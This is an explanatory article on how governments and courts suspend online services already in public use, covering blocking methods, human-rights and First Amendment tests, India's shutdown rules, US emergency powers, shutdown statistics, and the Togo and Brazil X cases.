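# Legal precedents for governments suspending software services already in public use

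## What it means to suspend a service people already use

A suspension order is an act by a government or court that stops a digital service already available to the public, either for a set time or until someone meets certain conditions. Governments have used such orders against messaging apps, social networks, video platforms and, more recently, AI chatbots. Internet shutdowns are broader, deliberately disrupting internet or mobile access for a place or a whole country. *When repression meets resistance*, the yearly report of the digital rights group Access Now, records 313 shutdowns in 2025. More narrowly, a regulator may tell one company to switch off one feature in one country. In June 2026 a United States order took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline worldwide.

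Few of the laws behind these orders mention AI, and many concern other subjects, such as telecoms licences, sanctions or personal data. An order's practical effect depends less on its legal label than on which company receives it, so it helps to know which companies a service relies on to reach its users.

### From a phone to a service and back

Suppose a user in Leeds opens a chat app, installed some months ago from Apple's or Google's store, and sends a question. The app has the service's domain name, such as example.com, but the phone needs a numerical IP address to connect. It looks up the address in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS), usually through a server run by the user's internet provider. This lookup happens before the phone requests any particular page and reveals only the domain, according to *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025), a paper from the Internet Society, a nonprofit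 that promotes an open internet. The phone then connects over the provider's network to a server at that address, which the service's operator often rents from a cloud company. The operator's software checks the account, produces an answer and sends it back. A payment firm collects the monthly subscription, or an advertising network pays to show the user ads.

A government can send an order to any of these companies. The operator has the most precise control because it can close the service entirely, close it in one country, switch off one feature or bar one group of users without affecting anyone else's service. Section 133 of the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to require an operator in breach of its duties to take specified steps, but only in relation to the service in the United Kingdom or its British users. An operator abroad may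 ignore the regulator, so legislators also created powers over the other companies in the chain.

An order to the cloud host takes the service down for app and browser users in every country. The Internet Society, which opposes most blocking, recommends in *DNS Blocking* that governments work with hosting providers to remove illegal material. That advice concerns particular material, however, and a host that cuts off a whole service also removes its lawful content. The operator normally keeps its code and can move to another host if one will accept it. The American law against the video app TikTok tried to prevent such a move within the United States. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, the law covers companies that provide hosting and distribution services.

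Removing an app from a country's app stores stops new downloads and updates there, but installed copies and the website keep working. The effect grows over time as unfixed bugs and security holes accumulate in the installed copies.

The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) describes two common ways for internet providers to carry out a blocking order. In a DNS block, the provider's directory returns a false answer when a phone looks up the banned name. In an IP block, the provider refuses to connect its customers to the service's address. Either way, the service still works normally outside the country. Users inside it can switch to another directory or use a VPN, which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere, and the operator can move to a new address.

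Blocks also affect unrelated content, because one IP address may serve many websites and a DNS block cannot target a single page. Italy's "Piracy Shield" system, which requires providers to block illegal sports streams within 30 minutes of a rightsholder's request, has repeatedly cut off legitimate services, including Google Drive. The Internet Society campaigns against blocking, so it has reason to emphasize such failures, but they result from how the network operates.

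Cutting off the payment firm leaves the service running, and a user who pays nothing may not notice for months. Britain's Online Safety Act treats payment firms as "ancillary services", along with search engines, advertising networks and social platforms that display the service's content, and a court can order any of them to withdraw (section 144). The Act's examples don't include cloud hosts, but its definition looks wide enough to cover them, since it includes any service that directly or indirectly facilitates the provision of the target. Section 146 separately covers internet providers and app stores. *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*, a note by the law firm RPC, reports that the regulator pointed to these further measures alongside its fine of the message board. These measures only hurt a service that needs British money or British visitors.

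### The kinds of measure

Officials use the terms "block," "delist," "suspend" and "withdraw" loosely. Blocking a service stops internet providers' customers from reaching it, and delisting removes it from an app store or search engine. A suspended service can return once the operator fixes the problem or the suspension expires. In a withdrawal, the operator takes the product off the market without expecting to bring it back, sometimes because of an order and sometimes because complying with the rules would cost more than the market is worth.

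A government can suspend a service without banning it outright by making it unlawful to continue without a licence. The service then has to stop from the day the rule takes effect until an official grants one. Export controls, which require a licence to send listed technology abroad or to foreign nationals, can have this effect on a service with users in many countries. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions and some app bans, lets the president prohibit transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency.

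An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Regulators and private plaintiffs can ask for one against a service, and the operator can ask for one against the government to put a suspension order on hold.

Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), which covers 61 countries, found that 70.8% of shutdowns ended within a day. But blocks on particular content and services that were still active had already lasted a median of more than 900 days. That median excludes every block that a government has lifted, so it overstates how long a typical block lasts. Still, governments seem to have little reason to remove a block once it has lasted more than a few months.

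### Stopping a service versus refusing to let it launch

Many safety rules apply before a product reaches the public. A new medicine needs approval before patients can buy it, so if the regulator refuses, nobody has yet built a routine or a business around it. Suspending a service already in use can disrupt both. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the app had over 170 million American users, who had uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos in 2023 alone. The law in that case made it illegal to provide services to "distribute, maintain, or update" the app, and the last two verbs only make sense for something people already have. Congress allowed 270 days before the prohibitions took effect.

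Suspending a service that people already use also interrupts their speech. The US Supreme Court accepted that an effective ban on TikTok "burdens those users' expressive activity in a non-trivial way". Refusing to license a new app limits speech too, but the lost conversations are hypothetical, so it is hard for any particular person to complain of them.

Suspending a tool also affects people who depend on it for their work. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) includes guidance from NIST, the United States standards agency, that organisations should have a plan for telling people about the deactivation of an AI system, covering the reasons, workarounds and alternative processes. An order with immediate effect leaves very little time for this, unlike a retirement that a company schedules itself.

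Governments can still have good reason to act after launch. Once a service is in use, a regulator can point to actual injuries, whereas a body licensing it before launch has only forecasts. Suspending a widely used service disrupts many people, but if the service is harming people, waiting also exposes many of them to that harm.

### The human-rights test

Most states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 of this treaty protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, so it covers people who only read as well as people who post. *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out how the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets the article. A government may restrict expression only if the restriction meets four conditions, usually known as legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

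Suppose a government wants to block a messaging app during riots. Legality requires a public law that is precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it and does not give officials unfettered discretion. A minister's phone call to the telecom companies would not meet this requirement. The block must also serve one of a closed list of aims: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Stopping riots falls under public order, but sparing the president from criticism is not a permitted aim. The block is unnecessary if the government could get the same protection without restricting expression, for example by putting more police on the streets. Proportionality requires that the block can work, that it is the least intrusive measure that might, and that its benefits are at least as great as its harm to rights. A block on the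 whole app fails this test if the operator could close the few channels where people are planning attacks.

The government bears the burden of proof. It has to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat. The Committee also said that restrictions on websites and other online systems should generally be specific to content, and that "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems" are incompatible with Article 19. An order against an entire service is therefore harder to justify than one against specific content.

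The least intrusive order usually goes to the operator, since only the operator can remove a single channel or feature. If the operator refuses, most of the remaining tools are cruder. The British *Online Safety Act* ranks these tools. Ofcom can ask a court to order blocking only if cutting off payments, advertising and search either has not prevented significant harm or would be unlikely to. The judge must find the order proportionate to the risk and consider the rights of British users. The order must have an expiry date and, as far as possible, avoid affecting other internet services. In urgent cases the Act allows interim orders, even without prior notice to the affected companies, but Ofcom must explain why it gave no notice. To decide how much notice and hearing due process requires in an emergency, courts weigh the urgency against the risk of a mistake.

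### The levels of scrutiny under the First Amendment

American judges start from a different place. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and how strictly a court examines a law depends on what the law does to speech. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) puts the levels side by side:

| Level | Applies to | What the law must satisfy |
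|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that target speech for its content | The least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws that burden speech | Advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
| Rational-basis review | Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as fraud or obscenity | Any reasonably conceivable facts that could justify it |

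The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the justices reversed an appeals court that had used rational-basis review to assess a conversion therapy ban as applied to talk therapy. According to the news site SCOTUSblog, the justices repeated that content-based laws trigger strict scrutiny.

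TikTok lost under intermediate scrutiny, which applied because the government's reason for the law, stopping China from collecting Americans' data, was unrelated to the content of the videos. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and they stressed that their holding was narrow. The appeals court had upheld the same law while assuming strict scrutiny, so a law like this can survive that standard too, at least where national security is at stake.

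An American court applying intermediate scrutiny could uphold an order that breaches the Covenant, because Article 19 requires the least restrictive means, which intermediate scrutiny does not require.

Courts have not decided which level of scrutiny would apply to an order against an AI model. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs qualify as speech. Even if they don't, users might rely on their own right to receive information. The government's stated reason would probably matter a great deal. An order based on what a model might tell people looks content-based, while one based on who controls the model looks more like the TikTok law.

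### How AI models reach their users

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems that a company keeps for itself to releases that anyone can download in full. The effect of a suspension depends on whether anyone outside the company has the weights.

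Users with API access have no copy of the model. Their requests travel down the chain described above to servers the provider controls, and the answers travel back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. One decision affects every user at once, including the customers of other companies that built products on the API.

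Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of those powers over that copy. The model runs on the user's own machine and sends no requests through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot switch it off even if ordered to. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can also trivially disable the filters that come with an open model, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards. A leak has the same result as a deliberate release, so a developer may also be unable to recall a model it meant to keep closed.

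Governments can still restrict an open-weight model after its release. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users, although existing copies remain. A court can order a company that runs an open model as a public service to stop, as it can any other operator. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main levers left after release. A government could also outlaw possession of a model, but it would then have to find the copies one by one. A single order can stop all use of an open-weight model only before release, so waiting for evidence, usually an advantage, becomes a disadvantage.

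The best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba supply many of the strongest. A government that suspends a closed model should expect some of its users to move to a somewhat weaker open model that nobody can suspend. *MAIAM* opposes open release of the most capable systems, but it lists reduced dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. Each sudden suspension gives businesses another reason to want that independence.

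## Orders to telecom operators to shut down the internet

A shutdown order is the crudest way to suspend an online service. It requires telecom companies to stop carrying data, which cuts off every app, website and AI chatbot that depends on their networks in the area. Officials don't need the cooperation of a company running the service from abroad. The telecom companies can't easily refuse, because they hold government licences and have their towers and staff in the country.

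India ordered over twice as many internet shutdowns between 2019 and 2025 as Iraq, the country with the second most in a dataset from the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre. India also has detailed rules for ordering shutdowns, so it is a good test of how much written safeguards achieve. American powers to order shutdowns are older and vaguer, and officials have hardly used them.

### The Indian procedure

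India's main power to order shutdowns is in section 20(2) of *The Telecommunications Act, 2023*, which Parliament passed to replace a telegraph law from 1885. The central government, a state government, or an officer specially authorised by either may suspend any telecom service or class of services during a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. They must also judge the suspension "necessary or expedient" for at least one of these purposes: India's sovereignty and integrity, defence and state security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to an offence. They must record their reasons in writing.

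The Act does not define "public emergency" or "public safety". In 1976, India's Supreme Court interpreted the same phrases in the old telegraph law. *Freedom of Internet and State Control* (Malik, 2025) explains that the court read the two phrases together and tied them to the listed purposes, so not every inconvenience counts as an emergency. Officials still judge for themselves whether a situation qualifies. "Expedient" is also a lower standard than the human-rights test of necessity, since a measure can be expedient even when a milder one would have worked.

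The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* partly close that gap. Before issuing an order, an official must consider whether any other reasonable means would achieve the aim. Normally, the Union Home Secretary signs orders for the central government, and the secretary in charge of the home department signs them for a state. Both are senior civil servants. The order must state its reasons, define the area and type of service, and last no longer than 15 days. The government must publish it. A police officer of at least superintendent rank sends it to the telecom company's "nodal officer", an employee designated to receive and carry out these orders.

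If "unavoidable circumstances" prevent the home secretary from signing, an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank can sign instead. The home secretary then has 24 hours to confirm the order, or it lapses, so a shutdown of a few hours can end before confirmation is due. Malik records an example from October 2022, when similar rules from 2017 applied. A senior police officer cut the internet around part of Srinagar, in Kashmir, for six hours, and the home department confirmed the order.

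The review committee must receive a copy of every order within 24 hours. Within five days of the order, it must meet and record whether the order complied with the Act. In a state, the chief secretary chairs the committee, and the other two members are the law secretary and another secretary who can't be the home secretary. The committee may set the order aside, but its members are all civil servants in the government that issued it, and none is a judge.

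Parliament also gave the central government a broader power, in section 21(f), to suspend any or all telecom services to protect national security or friendly relations with foreign states, or in the event of war. The 2024 rules implement only section 20, so their 15-day limit, review committee and duty to publish don't apply to an order under section 21, though a court could still review it.

### One week in Malkangiri

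On 7 December 2025, members of the Koya tribal community attacked a village in Malkangiri district, in the eastern Indian state of Odisha, because they believed people there had killed a Koya woman. The state government suspended internet services in the district the following evening, blaming "anti-social elements" for spreading false and inflammatory messages on WhatsApp, Facebook and X. The Indian legal group SFLC.in logged each order in a post it now hosts alongside its *Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The last column below adds the review committee's deadline, assuming the state issued each order when it took effect.

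| Order | In force from | Until | Hours | Committee must meet by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 December, 6 p.m. | 9 December, 6 p.m. | 24 | 13 December |
| First extension | 9 December, 6 p.m. | 10 December, noon | 18 | 14 December |
| Second extension | 10 December, noon | 11 December, noon | 24 | 15 December |
| Third extension | 11 December, noon | Midnight that night | 12 | 16 December |
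| Fourth extension | 12 December, 12 a.m. | Midnight that night | 24 | 17 December |
| Fifth extension | 13 December, 12 a.m. | Midnight that night | 24 | 18 December |
| Sixth extension | 14 December, 12 a.m. | 15 December, noon | 36 | 19 December |

SFLC.in describes the third extension as running until noon the next day, but its 12-hour duration and the start time of the next order both suggest that it ended at midnight.

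The shutdown lasted 162 hours, well under 15 days, and every order expired before the committee had to review it. Four of the seven deadlines fell after service had returned. The committee could have met earlier, and finding the first order unlawful might have discouraged the extensions. But the rules don't require it to meet before an order expires, and they don't limit the number of extensions. A law on suspending AI services would have the same gap if it limited the length of each order but not the total length of the suspension.

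SFLC.in could not find any of the orders on the state's official notifications page, although some news reports had reproduced the text of the first order. Over the week, the state's reason changed from stopping the violence to preventing "any resurgence" of it. The second reason is hard to disprove, because the state can treat a day without violence as evidence that the shutdown is working.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2020

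Several of the 2024 safeguards come from *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2020. District magistrates had cut internet, landline and mobile services across Jammu and Kashmir on 4 August 2019, just before the central government revoked the region's special status. They used section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a general power to deal with nuisances and threats to public order. Anuradha Bhasin, a journalist, challenged the restrictions.

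The court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, and that any restriction on either must be proportionate. Officials must assess the alternatives before suspending service, publish their orders so that people can challenge them in court, and review suspensions periodically. Judges can review any suspension, and indefinite suspensions are unlawful.

The court did not order the government to reconnect Kashmir. Some slow mobile service returned within months, but the restrictions lasted 550 days in total, the longest shutdown in any democracy, according to *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things. The article criticises the court for outsourcing decisions. In a second Kashmir case, in May 2020, the judges left the question of restoring faster mobile data to a committee of officials under the Union Home Secretary,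 whose own ministry was among those defending the restrictions.

The judgment also left the suspension rules in place. Mishi Choudhary, the lawyer who founded SFLC.in, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020) that nobody had examined whether the rules were constitutional. She added that people would have to go back to court over each new shutdown to argue that it was an abuse of power. Litigation is an expensive remedy for a shutdown that may last a day.

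Judges have helped users more when they acted during a shutdown. In 2019 the Gauhati High Court ordered the state of Assam to restore mobile internet because normal conditions had returned. In July 2023, two months into a shutdown in Manipur, the state's High Court ordered a limited restoration through broadband connections and a list of approved mobile numbers. The shutdown continued until December.

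### Whether the states obey

Malik compared shutdowns from 2021 to 2024 with the court's guidelines and the rules, and found repeated violations. Malik chose the cases deliberately rather than at random, so the study can't establish what share of orders break the rules, and probably nobody else can either. In a written answer to parliament, *Amendment to Telecommunication, Act 2023* (Department of Telecommunications, 2024), a minister said the central government had no plans to release quarterly compliance reports. The minister also rejected an independent inquiry into the effects of shutdowns, and said policing and public order were matters for the states.

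In December 2025, Assam suspended mobile internet in two districts under the 1885 telegraph law and the 2017 rules, both of which India had already replaced. According to SFLC.in, the state's recent orders also had no end date, which *Anuradha Bhasin* expressly forbids. Given these errors, the state probably gave little thought to proportionality.

The reasons in these orders are often interchangeable. SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* describes orders in Manipur that the state renewed every five days with the same justification. Orders from Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 identified particular cell towers or a radius in kilometres and distinguished 2G from faster data, but they still relied on vague references to "anti-national elements" and misuse of social media. The new rules seem to have made orders more specific about the areas and services affected, while changing the justifications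 little.

Some orders also exceed the power to suspend the internet. The Internet Society's *Unlawful Expansion of Internet Shutdown Powers in India* (2025), a guest article by SFLC.in, discusses orders from the state of Bihar that suspended the internet and separately blocked named apps, including the defunct social network Google+. India has a different law for blocking apps, section 69A of its Information Technology Act. Exam shutdowns also fit the statute poorly. Malik lists one across the state of Jharkhand in September 2024, for five hours on each of two days, to stop cheating in a recruitment exam. Section 20 does not list cheating among its purposes, so officials would have to treat it as a threat to public order or an incitement to commit an offence.

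SFLC.in campaigns against shutdowns and has an interest in finding violations. But anyone can check whether an order is on a government website, and the group says it obtained many of the orders it has seen only through freedom of information requests. The rules also set no deadline for publishing orders, and one that appears a month later is of little use to someone who wanted to challenge the shutdown.

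Officials have also resisted publishing the results of reviews. In February 2024, the Supreme Court of India clarified in *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* that governments must publish a review committee's final order, though not its deliberations. The 2024 rules, issued nine months later, require governments to publish only the suspension order and include no penalty for an official who signs an unlawful one.

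### The American president's power over radio and wire

The closest American equivalent is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606). It lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control, under different rules for radio and wire. Congress added the power over wire in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

| | Radio | Wire |
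|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What the president must find | Action is necessary in the interest of national security or defence | The same |
| What the president may do | Suspend or change the regulator's rules, close stations, remove equipment, or let a government department take control | The same, for wire facilities |
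| When the power ends | The president decides how long to suspend or change the rules | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if both houses of Congress choose a date |

A hurricane could therefore justify a proclamation covering radio stations but not telephone cables, though the president would still need a reason connected to national security or defence. Congress may no longer be able to use a concurrent resolution to end the wire power early. Such a resolution does not go to the president for signature, and the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't bypass the president in this way to override the executive.

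The owner of a facility can get compensation when the government uses or controls it. The president works out a fair sum and asks Congress to pay. An owner who thinks the sum is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. This compensation is tied to "use or control", so an owner whose facility the president only closes would probably have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The section doesn't compensate customers who lose their service.

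Lawyers disagree about whether these powers apply to the internet. The Act defines wire communication broadly, as sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds "of all kinds" by wire or cable, and includes the facilities and services incidental to sending them. An internet provider's cables and switches easily fit that definition. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire under the Act. Mobile towers use radio, so the looser set of emergencies that applies to radio might cover them.

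The argument against reading the statute to allow a national internet shutdown is that Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies, whose offices the government could occupy one at a time. Closing "any facility or station" is an unnatural description of disconnecting a country of over 300 million people. Courts have also become reluctant to find enormous powers in old, general language. Even if the statute does allow a national shutdown, the government would struggle to defend one under the First Amendment because it would silence almost everyone.

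In 2010, senators proposed a cybersecurity bill that opponents said would create an internet "kill switch". Philip Reitinger, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that section 706 and other laws already addressed the president's emergency powers, and suggested adjusting them instead of passing an overlapping law. The bill failed. No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, so no court has settled how far it extends. Based on its text alone, the section seems more likely to cover internet providers than not. It less clearly covers a data centre running an AI model, which mainly computes answers rather than carrying messages.

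### Cutting mobile service in one place

American officials have a more practical procedure for local emergencies, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which the government adopted in 2006. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York had cut mobile service in several road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. A federal advisory committee thought such decisions needed coordination.

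A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee or the federal homeland security operations centre can request a shutdown through the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with telecom companies. The Coordinating Center asks questions to establish whether a shutdown is necessary, checks that the request is genuine and notifies the mobile carriers in the area. The official who made the request uses a similar process to restore service. The government describes the arrangement as voluntary, so it gives nobody a new legal power to compel the carriers.

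In the best-known American shutdown, a public rail agency cut off mobile service without the carriers' help. On 11 August 2011, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) expected a protest in its San Francisco stations over a fatal shooting by its police, so it turned off its own equipment that carried mobile signals underground for about three hours. The protest did not take place that day, but passengers could not call for help by mobile phone. BART's board later adopted a policy limiting such cuts to extraordinary circumstances. In 2013 California passed a law that generally requires a judge's order before a government body interrupts communications, with an exception for extreme emergencies.

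In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text of SOP 303 and its list of questions. The department withheld almost all of it, and EPIC sued. A district judge ruled for EPIC in 2013, but the appeals court reversed in *EPIC v. DHS* (2015), relying on an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. EPIC argued that the government had to identify the people at risk, but the judges found it sufficient that a bomber who knew the procedure might defeat it and endanger anyone nearby. They told the district court to consider whether the department could release some parts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

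The security argument has some force for details such as how the centre verifies a caller, but it is weaker for the criteria that justify cutting off a neighbourhood's phones. In India, a citizen can at least compare an official's order with public rules, while an American who suspects a misuse of SOP 303 can't read the full standard that officials were supposed to apply.

### How many shutdowns there are

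Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since it began counting in 2016. It now counts 304 for 2024 and 289 for 2023. It first reported 296 for 2024, the figure Malik uses, and added others as evidence emerged. The 2025 figure is a first count, so comparing it with the corrected 304 probably understates the rise.

At least 95 of the 2025 shutdowns were in Myanmar and 65 in India, together just over half the total. The country figures show where people lost access, regardless of who cut it off. Access Now attributes the shutdowns in Myanmar to nine perpetrators, with the military regime responsible for 76.

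Shutdown totals depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown and how many can be verified. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio), Access Now's full report on 2025, treats each exam period as a single shutdown, since that roughly matches the number of times officials decide to impose one. Iraq's six entries for exams cover 36 nationwide cuts and another 16 in its Kurdistan region. In Russia, emerging information suggests that the government imposed hundreds or even thousands of disruptions in 2025, but Access Now had catalogued only 17 within the country when it published, because so many events are hard to document and it was still verifying the rest.

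The total also includes blocks on individual platforms and connections so slow that people can't use them. This probably explains why the United States appears for the first time, with a single entry. American telecom companies were not cutting off the internet, so the entry is most likely the few hours in January 2025 when TikTok went offline there.

The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre record no shutdowns in North America, although they also count service blocks. TikTok switched itself off before a legal deadline, which they and Access Now may classify differently. They count 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now counts 11. The Internet Society seems to count separately many cuts that Access Now groups together.

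Its dataset grades the evidence for each incident. An "acknowledged" shutdown is one that a government, or sometimes an internet provider, has admitted. A "confirmed" one has strong support from network measurements or from a digital rights group able to make them. An "unconfirmed" one has been reported by residents and local organisations, but nobody has been able to verify it technically, often because it affected a small area with few measuring points. Long-term trends call for caution because older incidents are more often unconfirmed and some of the measurement data from before 2022 has disappeared.

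### What governments use them for

Access Now links 125 of the 2025 shutdowns to armed conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to exams. Some belong to two groups, such as the six that accompanied both an election and protests. The reason a government gave for a shutdown may differ from these circumstances. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety.

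Governments' reasons for shutdowns can be sincere and still not justify them. Russia has mostly presented its mobile shutdowns as a defence against drones, but Access Now points out that drones don't strictly need mobile internet and that many of the shutdowns happened in places without drone attacks. Shutdowns during exams have an obvious purpose, but students can still cheat with ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces, and everyone else loses their connection too.

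Shutdowns also cause harm that officials may not expect. In March 2026, Jammu and Kashmir restricted mobile data, calls and text messages during protests over the killing of Iran's supreme leader. Students applying for India's medical entrance exam then couldn't receive the one-time passwords needed to complete the form, and SFLC.in asked the education ministry for another login method and a later deadline.

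Shutdowns may also spread between countries. In the Internet Society's data, a country with no recorded shutdown had a 9.5% chance of imposing its first in a given year if a neighbour had one the year before, and about a 1% chance otherwise. Neighbours often share wars and political crises, so the difference doesn't prove that governments copy each other.

Seventy-five shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. The largest new one began on 8 January 2026, when Iran cut off the internet nationwide during mass protests. Traffic fell by around 98% after the United States and Israel began air strikes, according to Cloudflare figures that SFLC.in cites. People could not look up which areas had been bombed or which medical facilities were affected. In August, the Internet Society described the shutdown as ongoing. By then it had lasted about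 twice as long as the longest national shutdown in the society's 2019 to 2025 data, which lasted 102 days. Uganda also cut internet access in January, during an election that gave its president a seventh term.

### The Togo ruling and its aftermath

International courts have ruled against shutdowns, usually long after service returned. The leading case concerns Togo, which cut the internet during protests in September 2017. Amnesty International Togo, several other groups and a journalist sued the government in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In June 2020 the court held that Togo had violated the plaintiffs' freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that internet access was not a fundamental right in itself, but that the law should protect it as a "derivative" right because people need it to exercise that freedom. Togo argued that it had acted for national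 security, but it could not point to a national law that authorised the shutdown, and so failed the first part of the human-rights test, legality.

The court awarded each applicant two million CFA francs, about €3,000, and ordered Togo to prevent another shutdown. Almost exactly five years later, protests broke out over a new constitution. Rosson and Anthonio report that the authorities blocked Facebook, YouTube, Signal, Telegram and the search engine DuckDuckGo, some of them for as long as three months. From 1 July to 5 September 2025, they also slowed the internet so much that it was effectively useless from 9 a.m. to midnight every day.

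A payment of €3,000 per applicant was unlikely to deter a government that felt threatened by protests, but the ruling has had more influence as a precedent. In 2025 the same court declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful. Civil society groups in Kenya have challenged four shutdowns in the country's High Court, and they hope for a judgment that binds the government before the next shutdown.

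## Orders to block a single platform across a country

A blocking order cuts off one service and leaves the rest of the network running. Governments can tolerate a block for much longer than a shutdown, so it matters a great deal who signs the order and whether the company can respond first. In Brazil, a judge suspended the social network X. In India, Nigeria and several other countries, ministers or civil servants decide. Under British and European Union law, a judge decides, usually after a regulator has tried milder measures.

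### Brazil's suspension of X

The dispute that took X offline began on 7 August 2024, when Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, gave X two hours to block nine accounts or be fined R$50,000 (about $8,900) for each day of delay. Police were investigating people who had allegedly used social media to threaten federal officers and publish their personal details. Moraes (2024) recounted in his vote defending the suspension that Google and Meta had received similar orders and complied in time.

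X did not comply, and court officials could not reach its Brazilian representative. On 16 August Moraes threatened the company's administrator with arrest and a personal fine of R$20,000 a day. The next day, X said it was closing its Brazilian office to protect its staff but would keep the service available. That gave Moraes a second ground for acting, because Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating in the country to have a representative who can answer to its courts.

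On 24 August Moraes ruled that X and the satellite internet company Starlink, both controlled by Elon Musk, formed a single economic group, which made Starlink liable for X's fines. He then gave X 24 hours to name a representative. X had not replied by the deadline on 29 August.

The order of 30 August suspended X throughout Brazil until the company obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Moraes sent it to the head of Anatel, the telecoms regulator, who had to enforce it and report back within 24 hours.

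The order also required Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, along with VPN apps such as NordVPN and Proton VPN, which many people use for ordinary security. Moraes suspended that part the same day, reasoning that X might still comply and that other companies should not be disrupted needlessly. He kept a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a VPN or similar tool to reach X.

On 2 September a panel of five of the court's eleven justices unanimously upheld the suspension. Moraes could have sent the case to the full court, where two justices appointed by former president Jair Bolsonaro might have objected or slowed the vote, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court panel unanimously upholds judge's decision to block X nationwide*. The panel also kept the VPN fine but limited it to conduct meant to defraud the court's decision. Cármen Lúcia (2024), another justice on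 the panel, explained that VPNs remained lawful for other purposes. Brasil de Fato quoted a reservation from a third justice, Luiz Fux, that the decision should not apply indiscriminately to people who had taken no part in the case.

The narrower wording did little for people who only wanted to read X, because the fine covered opening X through a VPN. The bar association challenged the fine in a case at the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). The prosecutor-general's office (Procuradoria-Geral da República, 2024) argued that nobody could use that type of case to attack one of the court's own decisions. A drawback of having a country's highest court issue a suspension order is that no higher national court can correct it.

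X held out for several more weeks. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that in mid-September the court took R$18.35 million from frozen accounts belonging to X and Starlink and then released the accounts. X then changed its servers, and Brazilians could reach it again for two days. Moraes responded by fining X R$5 million a day. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024) reports that he also told Anatel to cut off access through Cloudflare, Fastly and EdgeUno. These companies relay traffic for huge numbers of websites, so a careless block on their addresses would have blocked many unrelated services.

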